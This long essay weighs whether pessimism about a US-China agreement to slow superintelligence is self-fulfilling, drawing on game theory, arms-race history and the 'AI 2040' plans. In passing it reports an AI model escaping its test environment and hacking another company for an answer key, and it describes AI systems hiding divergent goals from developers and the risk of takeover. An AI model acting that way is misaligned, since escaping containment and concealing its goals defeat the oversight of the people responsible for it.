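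A sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect others to withdraw. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and holds $20 million in cash and $90 million in good loans, which it can sell quickly only at half their value. If depositors withdraw $30 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells $20 million of loans to raise the other $10 million. It then has $70 million of loans to cover the $70 million it still owes, so any further withdrawals leave it unable to repay everyone. The thousands of depositors are therefore in a stag hunt, where each one's best choice depends on what the others do. A depositor who expects less than 30% of deposits to be withdrawn can safely wait, but one who expects more should withdraw too.

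Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. British drivers keep left because they expect each other to, but they all know this, so it is only a convention. Two governments that race, but know that each would stop if the other did, are in a similar position, and frank talks might help them. Talks will be harder if each government instead takes the other's racing as proof that its rival always meant to dominate.

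Biggs also finds that the historical evidence for the famous example of bank runs is weak. Runs did force some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. Banks that failed in the 1930s were already different from those that survived, and the pessimistic depositors were often right. To show that a prophecy fulfilled itself, researchers must show that events would have gone differently if people had believed something else. Psychologists can test this by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils are especially promising, and those pupils do score somewhat better on later tests, but they cannot randomly assign beliefs to governments.

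### Three premises

The objection to pessimism about coordination has three premises:

1. What governments and companies do depends on what they expect of each other.
2. Public pessimism changes those expectations.
3. The change is large enough to alter the outcome.

Premise 1 is false in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side defects whatever it expects the other to do. It is true in a stag hunt, but a change in expectations matters only if it crosses the belief threshold. In the earlier example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, the threshold was 57%, so a fall in confidence from 60% to 55% would end cooperation, while a fall from 90% to 70% or from 40% to 20% would change nothing.

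Outsiders rarely know how close a government's confidence is to the threshold below which it would defect. If that confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%, lowering it by one percentage point has a 1 in 40 chance of making the government defect. Slight pessimism therefore does a small amount of harm on average, though in most cases it does none.

Pessimists can also change how much a government fears losing. People who predict that a rival will cheat often add that its victory would be unbearable. In the same example, lowering the value of life under the rival from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the threshold for cooperating from 57% to 84%. A government that was 70% confident in its rival would then stop cooperating, even though it trusted the rival as much as before. Describing the other side as monstrous may therefore do more damage than soberly predicting that it will break a treaty.

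Whether premise 2 is true depends largely on who is speaking. An academic who gives an AI treaty a 5% chance probably doesn't influence any decision-makers. But when Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't, he was also telling Beijing what the United States intended to do. Chinese officials then had good reason to expect less American restraint. Carlsmith warns that prophecies can be self-fulfilling in this way, and that cooperation is more likely when each side signals more credibly that it will do its part.

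Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, because governments have many other reasons to compete. Intelligence reports, military budgets and new weapons probably affect their expectations far more than commentators do.

Pessimism can also cause failure by stopping people from looking for solutions, whatever rivals expect of each other. Grace describes AI safety researchers who spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good "godlike" AI, found it too hard, and still thought it delusional to try to coordinate a slowdown. Her account is a caricature, as she more or less admits, but the mechanism is plausible. If nobody thinks inspections are worth designing, no design will be ready when governments want one. This can happen even in a prisoner's dilemma, where the players need someone to find a way to change the payoffs. An ordinary writer's pessimism probably matters most here, because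 researchers and their funders read such work.

### Kant on hope and William James on trust

In 1793 Kant answered the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that humanity as a whole would never make moral progress. Kant argued that people have a duty to help make later generations better, and that they could not fulfil it if improvement were impossible. He thought it was up to his opponents to prove that progress was impossible, and that past failure did not prove it. People had failed to fly throughout history until they went up in balloons in 1783. Kant applied the same reasoning to peace between states.

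Havugimana (2017) notes that Kant also rejected idealism that treats moral progress as a fine thought with no practical use. In a 1798 essay, Kant came close to Merton's idea, remarking that a prophet can foretell events if he causes them himself. His example was politicians who insist on taking people as they are, when their own unjust rule made people that way.

Kant's argument is a good answer to someone who says that states have never given up a decisive weapon and are therefore excused from trying. But it is a poor guide to policy. Hardly any political aim has been proved impossible, so his test allows a government to pursue a world federation, a perfect missile shield or almost anything else, and it gives no way to decide how much effort to put into each. It also doesn't refute a pessimist who expects an agreement to fail but still works toward it.

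William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some things can happen only if people first believe in them. He imagines a few bandits robbing a train full of brave passengers. The bandits succeed because they can rely on each other, while each passenger fears that anyone who resists will be shot before the others help. If every passenger believed the whole carriage would resist together, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

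Optimism is not enough. Elsewhere James describes a mountaineer who has to leap across a chasm, and whose confidence helps him land safely. But a passenger on the train whose confidence leads him to resist the bandits alone will probably be killed. He needs the others to be confident too, and to know that they are. The same is true of states, so American leaders' hope achieves little unless Chinese leaders can see a reason to share it. Some passengers may also be working with the bandits, in which case the belief that everyone will resist is false no matter how many people hold it.

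### What states make of anarchy

The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave pessimism a larger role in his 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*. In a stag hunt, expectations change what the players do, and Wendt thinks repeated hostility also changes what they want. He argued that the lack of a world government doesn't by itself make states rivals. Two states that meet for the first time have no reason to assume the worst, and they learn to be enemies or friends over time by interpreting and responding to each other's gestures. Wendt later pointed out that five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than 500 British ones.

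Realists reply that governments can't risk experimenting. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who advised that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Mearsheimer asks why, if ideas shape world politics so strongly, states have competed for power for centuries under so many different religions and ideologies.

Posen's rule can't be right as it stands. Arming can also lead to the worst outcome, since a frightened rival may attack first, so the rule forbids arming as well as disarming. The United States also doesn't prepare for a British nuclear attack, although one is possible. Mearsheimer's question is harder to answer. Wendt can say that a long history of hostility gives states good grounds for fear, so bad relations tend to persist. But then governments can't escape them just by deciding to think differently. Gorbachev had to give up weapons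 that the West feared, and it took him years to convince Western leaders that he was sincere, but superintelligence may be only a few years away.

### The story of an AI race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned early about talk of an AI race. They considered the dangers of such talk separately from those of an actual race, and the risks they named included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) similarly argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind.

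Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that Chinese policy aimed to spread AI through the economy, that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies were racing each other to AGI.

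Many people who tell the story gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. Biggs lists this kind of gain among the reasons false beliefs spread. That people gain from these beliefs doesn't prove them false, and some who hold them are plainly sincere.

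The story could also mislead governments about what they would gain by winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argue that racing is in nobody's interest. If they are right, a government that constantly hears that the winner will rule the world may start racing for a level of dominance that winning would not bring.

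Most of the evidence that China wasn't racing concerns what its leaders say and do in public, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. They could make many of the same public statements while running a secret programme, and Stalin was already building a bomb while his diplomats discussed banning it. Transformer's observation that Beijing had not concentrated the country's computing power in one project is better evidence, because such a project would be hard to hide. But China may have emphasised everyday uses of AI partly because it lacked chips, and it could change course once it had more, whatever Americans said.

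There is less evidence that the story fulfils itself. Transformer reports one conversation at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, just after the Trump administration published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single remark. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold.

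If China does race, it will be hard to tell whether American speeches were the reason, because American chip controls and the growing power of AI are possible causes too. The speeches may also have contributed indirectly by helping to justify the controls. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, yet he and Xi agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. So talk of a race doesn't rule out every kind of cooperation, though neither measure required anyone to slow down.

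### Did expectations drive past races?

Merton thought that war could begin in the same way as a bank run. Two countries believe war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" preparations with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to bring it on. The best-known candidate is the First World War. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Russia's army was growing, so a general who was sure of war had a reason to prefer an early one. Historians still disagree about how much this belief shaped German decisions in July 1914. Moltke's fear of Russia's growing strength also had some basis, unlike the false rumour that starts a bank run in Merton's account.

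The "missile gap" is a clearer case of a false belief. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States nevertheless deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union then built even faster, and by the early 1970s it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, as Americans had feared in the late 1950s.

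Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of this period, said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Since he helped make American decisions, his statement is strong evidence that mistaken expectations affected them, but much weaker evidence that those expectations caused the Soviet build-up. The Kennedy administration settled on most of its missiles after it knew that the missile gap was imaginary, partly under pressure from Congress and the Air Force. Soviet leaders had another reason to build more missiles, their humiliation in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been too low for much of the 1960s. If exaggerated fear had been the main cause of the arms race, those forecasts should have stayed too high.

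Predictions that nuclear weapons would spread may instead have helped to prevent it. Merton mentions a counterpart to the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. Kennedy warned in 1963 that many more countries might soon have the bomb "unless we are successful" in preventing it. After China tested a bomb the next year, President Johnson appointed a committee that urged much greater efforts against proliferation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The number of nuclear states stayed far below Kennedy's figures.

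Fear clearly helped motivate the treaty. But the forecasts may have been wrong from the start, since they tended to count countries that could build a bomb, including many that didn't want one. The absence of the predicted disaster therefore doesn't prove that the warnings prevented it. These cases suggest that expectations affect what governments do, but none shows that pessimism alone turned an achievable agreement into a failure.

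### The cost of false hope

Optimists can cause harm in much the same way. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan as if there would be no major war for ten years. It kept renewing this rule until it dropped the rule in 1932, a year before Hitler came to power. The rule gave ministers a standing argument against military spending, though a shortage of money also helped keep Britain's forces weak.

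Misplaced trust can also invite exploitation, as the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention shows. A country that stopped its AI research because of a promise it could not check might have no chance to correct the mistake. In the example with the 57% threshold, persuading a government that its rival is 80% reliable would be a disservice if the true figure were 30%.

False hope and false despair are errors about the same probability, and which is worse depends on the harm each would do. A bank's depositors lose little by withdrawing too early but may lose everything by waiting, which Biggs uses to explain why people act on rumours before they have evidence. Governments often see military threats the same way and prefer to be too suspicious. But if a race could itself kill everyone, excessive suspicion is no longer the safer mistake.

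### Believing, saying and acting

People who accuse pessimists of causing failure often don't distinguish between believing that an agreement is unlikely, saying so, and acting as if it were impossible.

Belief should follow the evidence, and the good effects of hope are not evidence that China or the United States will keep a promise. A private belief also can't affect a rival unless it influences what somebody says or does.

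An expert who exaggerates the chances of a treaty will probably be found out, and people will then stop trusting her forecasts, including the encouraging ones. She can avoid much of the harm of a pessimistic forecast by stating conditions, as Kennedy did. "5% under present policies, but 30% if both sides accept inspectors" is as honest as "5%", and it shows officials what would help. "It will never happen" is more discouraging than either forecast and usually less accurate.

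Pessimism does the most to cause failure when a government acts as if agreement were impossible, because its rivals can see what it does. It might refuse to discuss inspections, cancel talks or dismiss the officials who know how to negotiate. These steps are better evidence of its intentions than a gloomy speech. But believing that an agreement is unlikely does not require any of them. A government can expect the talks to fail, spend most of its effort preparing for that, and still offer to hold back if its rival verifiably does the same.

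Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to end self-fulfilling beliefs. He put more faith in deliberate changes to institutions, such as federal deposit insurance, which began after the crash. Insured depositors don't need to be optimistic about what other depositors will do. Biggs cites an estimate that earlier insurance schemes in some American states halved the number of suspensions caused by runs in the 1920s. Inspections could similarly reduce how much governments need to trust each other. In the earlier example, detecting cheating early lowered the belief threshold from 57% to about 12%, so a government that gave its rival only a one-in-five chance of keeping its word would still have reason to cooperate.

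People who predict that coordination will fail can also take steps that make it easier. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible, which gives rivals a reason not to expect one, but the outside evaluators at his company could help prove that the company had paused.

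## When it is too early to give up on agreement

Pessimistic forecasts can be wrong even when they influence nobody, perhaps because they rest on too little evidence. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has publicly offered the other a limit on how fast it develops the technology. Nobody knows how either would respond to a serious offer.

### How little anyone has tried

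Grace complained in 2022 that people worried about AI were far more ambitious about making it safe than about slowing it down. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow it down would be good, but she argued that people should think for a while before dismissing them all. She also suspected that people tended to treat every pressure as unlimited, so they counted a delay that couldn't last forever as no delay and a regulation that would miss one dangerous project as worthless.

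Her examples suggest that the pressure to build things is often weak. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are evidence that technology can be slowed, but none of them involved companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build something first.

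The lack of attempts also limits what anyone can learn from the absence of an agreement. Suppose you think a serious negotiation over AI has either a 30% or a 2% chance of success, and you start out considering the two equally likely. If nobody negotiates, you get no evidence about which is right. After three failures, you should give the more hopeful estimate a 27% probability of being right, and after ten failures, 3%.

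But governments may not have tried for an agreement because they don't want one, which would also be a reason for pessimism. Grace's complaint still applies to the two governments, but it is partly out of date. Since 2022 researchers have drafted a treaty and reviewed ways to verify one, and in 2026 some of the leading companies began asking for a slowdown.

### An option that can expire

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of being able to decide later, when you know more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some event in the next few years makes both governments want an agreement. Having a tested design for inspections by then would raise their chance of reaching one from 10% to 50%. Preparing the design therefore raises the overall chance of agreement by 8 percentage points, even though the work will probably go unused.

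Giving up is also harder to reverse than carrying on, because a government that has dismissed its negotiators will need time to replace them.

Verification could soon be much better. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a detailed "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the devices for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the devices would add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

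Alexander thinks the two countries could find about 98.5% of existing chips. He cites a calculation that a country secretly training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But hiding a dangerous project gets easier as chips and algorithms improve. In his view, agreements between countries that don't trust each other would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous system on a university department's hardware. So waiting for better inspection tools makes sense only for a while.

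### What shocks do to political will

Alexander argues for preparing a plan now by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the winners are those who already have a plausible plan. The historical evidence for this argument is mixed.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war. Within ten months their governments had agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban. Negotiators in Moscow were able to finish the text of the treaty in less than two weeks because diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and knew exactly where they disagreed. The main dispute was over how many inspections would be needed to detect underground tests, which the treaty left out.

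The crisis was not the only cause, since the public had been alarmed about radioactive fallout for years. The result was modest. Both countries continued testing underground for more than 25 years, and their arsenals kept growing.

Covid-19 was a much deadlier shock. The WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. That December, WHO members set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and it produced a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds (IISD, 2025). The agreement does not let the WHO order a country to close its borders, require vaccination or impose a lockdown, according to a clause quoted by the influenza research group ESWI. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said of the agreement, "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025).

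Negotiators still haven't finished the annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then struggle to tell which companies had used their data and owed them vaccines. The pandemic made this dispute harder to settle because rich countries hoarded doses.

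The difference in speed probably has several causes. The test ban needed the consent of only three governments, whose leaders had just been badly frightened, and they could replace the banned tests with underground ones. The pandemic talks involved almost every country and a costly dispute over who gets scarce medicine. Involving many countries doesn't always cause delay, though. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on warning each other of such accidents, but it required little more than sharing information. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that shocks lead governments to accept small commitments more readily than large ones.

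A shock can also turn governments against each other. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when they went from hostility to constant joint planning while still spying on each other. They had a common enemy in Germany. To cooperate like that after an AI disaster, leaders would have to see the technology as the enemy, but they might blame a foreign government or a careless company instead. A reader who commented on *AI 2040* thought the American government might simply take over the AI companies, since voters dislike them and the idea is easy to explain.

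The summer of 2026 was a small test of whether AI incidents lead to agreement. In one incident, Kokotajlo recounts, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key. AI companies then became more willing to accept outside evaluators, but the two governments still didn't agree to limit development.

### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting for a shock to bring about agreement can work only if the first shock is survivable. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a disaster that frightens governments without destroying them, and a 5% chance of one that ends everything. The survivable disaster then has a two-in-three chance of coming first. If half of such disasters led to an agreement, the chance that the first shock would produce one is one in three.

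AI may give less warning than this. Kokotajlo worries about hidden failures, in which an AI system realises that its goals differ from its developers' and conceals this until they can no longer stop it. Even a visible warning may be too vague to help. In the laboratory game with early warnings, only the precise warning seemed to improve groups' chances.

Time is also short if these forecasts are right. In July Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In November his group shortened its forecasts, and its members now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The pandemic talks took more than three years just to produce a text. Negotiators would have to reach an AI agreement far faster, and it would probably have to start before the monitoring devices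 were ready.

Plan A allows for this by starting with crude measures. In its first year, as described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare large chip purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop while existing models keep running. A complete stop is easier to check than a limit on the pace of development, but it requires more of governments, so a short deadline makes agreement technically simpler but politically harder.

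### A worked choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening. A full agreement would cut this to 5%, and management would cut it to 24%. A government can pursue only one. Management is certain to work, while a failed attempt at agreement leaves the risk at 30%.

If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it lowers the risk by 25*p* percentage points on average, compared with 6 for management. So the government should seek agreement if *p* is greater than 6/25, or 24%. (This threshold matches the risk under management only by coincidence.)

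Most governments can divide their effort between seeking agreement and managing the risk. The table assumes that a full effort to reach agreement would have a 20% chance of success, and that an agreement would reduce the risk to 5% with or without management.

| What the government does | Chance of agreement | Risk without agreement | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Only agreement | 20% | 30% | 25% |
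| Only management | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| Half and half, constant returns | 10% | 27% | 24.8% |
| Half and half, diminishing returns | 14% | 25.8% | 22.9% |
| Only management, but it makes agreement easier | 10% | 24% | 22.1% |

If returns are constant, so that half the effort achieves half as much, the government should put everything into management. But returns diminish when people do the most useful work first. If results grow with the square root of effort, half the effort achieves about 70% as much. Dividing the effort between agreement and management then works better than putting it all into either one, even though agreement falls short of the 24% threshold. The best share for agreement is a little over a third, but it would be only 2% or 3% if a full effort at agreement had a 5% chance of success.

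The last row shows what happens if management also provides something an agreement needs, such as a register of chips. Management can also make agreement less likely. Suppose diplomats have a 40% chance of reaching an agreement, so the overall risk is 20% without management. Adding management lowers that risk only if the chance of agreement stays above about 21%. A sabotage campaign that ended the talks would therefore raise the overall risk, even if it delayed the rival's programme as planned.

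Preparing for a shock can also be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a tested inspection design added 8 percentage points to the chance of agreement. For a government that already has management in place, this would lower the overall risk by about 1.5 points, a quarter of the reduction from management.

A failed agreement could also leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo points out that computing power would keep growing during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much. If failure raised the risk from 30% to 33%, the threshold for seeking agreement instead of management would rise from 24% to 32%. Plan A therefore puts each country's new data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. For example, China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. This might work, but persuading a government to build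 its most valuable infrastructure within its rival's reach could be as hard as getting it to agree to the slowdown.

### Hope without a well-coordinated world

How much depends on agreement is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded in 2022 that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero. In an apparently serious essay published on April Fools' Day, he proposed that people try to "die with dignity" by improving the odds of survival as much as they could, however bad they were. Each doubling of the odds would count as one unit of dignity. One doubling raises a 50% chance of survival to 67% and a 10% chance to 18%, but a 0.01% chance only to 0.02%.

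Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagreed about humanity's prospects. He argued in 2023 that it had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and had no great new ideas. Developers might get lucky and find that modest precautions were enough to make roughly human-level AI safe. Safe systems would then outnumber dangerous ones and could help monitor them. Karnofsky expected society to handle the problem badly, but he compared its safeguards to a mosquito net with holes in it, under which a person won't necessarily get malaria.

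Later events have counted somewhat against both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky was reassured that the best models of the time had been trained with very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed that this would change. Developers now rely on it heavily, and it can teach a model to chase high scores. Yudkowsky expected nobody to listen to the warnings in the end, but by 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had signed a public warning.

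Their disagreement matters here because the less a person expects from everything else, the less sense it makes to give up on agreement. To use invented numbers again, suppose someone close to Yudkowsky's view thinks the risk is 95%, and that management would cut it to 93% and an agreement to 20%. If she can pursue only one, she should seek agreement as long as its chance of success is above about 3%. Someone closer to Karnofsky's view might put the risk at 40%, or 20% with management and 10% with an agreement. He should seek agreement only if its chance of success is above 67%.

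But agreement isn't more likely just because it is the only hope. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a clever scheme will work just because everyone is doomed otherwise. He thought people who make one comfortable assumption tend to make more, and soon they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He wanted them to keep working in the world they expected, so that they could take advantage of any good luck.

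### Plans for different amounts of political will

A planner who can't predict how much governments will care can prepare for several possibilities. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a set of such plans, ranging from a strong international agreement down to the efforts of a few worried employees at a company that mostly ignored the danger. He also co-wrote *AI 2040*, which compares a similar set, with five other people. Hamamoto reports these estimates. The chance of avoiding a takeover comes from Eli Lifland, another co-author, and the last column gives the range across five of the six co-authors.

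| Plan | Who has to be willing | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | The United States and China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | The US government | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | The US government | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: spending some of the lead on safety | The leading company | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Nobody | 25% | 25–50% |

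*AI 2040* also includes a Plan S, an indefinite halt, which the table leaves out. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, and all of them come from people who recommend Plan A and don't entirely agree with one another. 80,000 Hours gives the authors' estimate for Plan A or something like it as 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thought it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

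Even rough figures help show what to work on. Compared with a race, Plan A lowers the chance of a takeover by 47 percentage points and domestic regulation lowers it by 20. Plan A is therefore the better single target if it is at least 43% as likely to happen as domestic regulation. The midpoints of the ranges put it at about 55% as likely, which favors Plan A, but some other values within the ranges would favor domestic regulation.

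The two plans can work together. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. Chip tracking, whistleblower protections and devices that monitor data centres would help with domestic regulation and could later support an international agreement.

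The table also gives a reason to prepare for a world with very little political will. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A lowers the overall risk of a takeover by 0.47 points. If the chance of the race is 37.5%, safety researchers could achieve the same reduction by raising the chance of avoiding a takeover during the race from 25% to a little over 26%. Someone with technical skills and no influence in Washington or Beijing may well find that easier.

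A ready plan is useful only if it is good enough. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader objected that restricting data centres would fail if researchers kept publishing better algorithms, and wanted to ban publishing advances in AI. Another participant replied that the plan already tries hard to slow algorithmic progress. Someone who had worked on the plan thought a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers, but was open to one if there was enough political will.

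### What should change an advocate's mind

People can say "not yet" after every failure. They can always blame weak effort, bad timing or poor tools, and sometimes they will be right. Advocates of agreement would be more convincing if they said in advance what would lower their estimates. Reasonable candidates include:

- One government repeatedly offers mutual inspections on equal terms, and the other refuses each time.
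- An AI system causes a disaster that both governments blame on the technology, a workable draft agreement exists, and a year later they still haven't started to negotiate.
- In realistic trials, teams hired to hide a large training run from inspectors usually succeed.
- Developers learn to train dangerous systems on hardware that nobody can track.

The first two would be evidence that governments are unwilling, and the third that their tools are inadequate. None would prove that agreement is impossible, but an advocate who had seen all three and still gave the same odds would be ignoring evidence. Likewise, if China and the United States let each other's inspectors into even one leading data centre, pessimists who had called that unthinkable should become more hopeful.

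Untraceable training would be different, because governments could no longer check whether an agreement was being kept, however willing they were. Alexander thinks it is probably decades away if governments take some modest steps to delay it. But it could come much sooner if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, so advocates who say it is too early to give up on agreement should also say how long they are prepared to wait.
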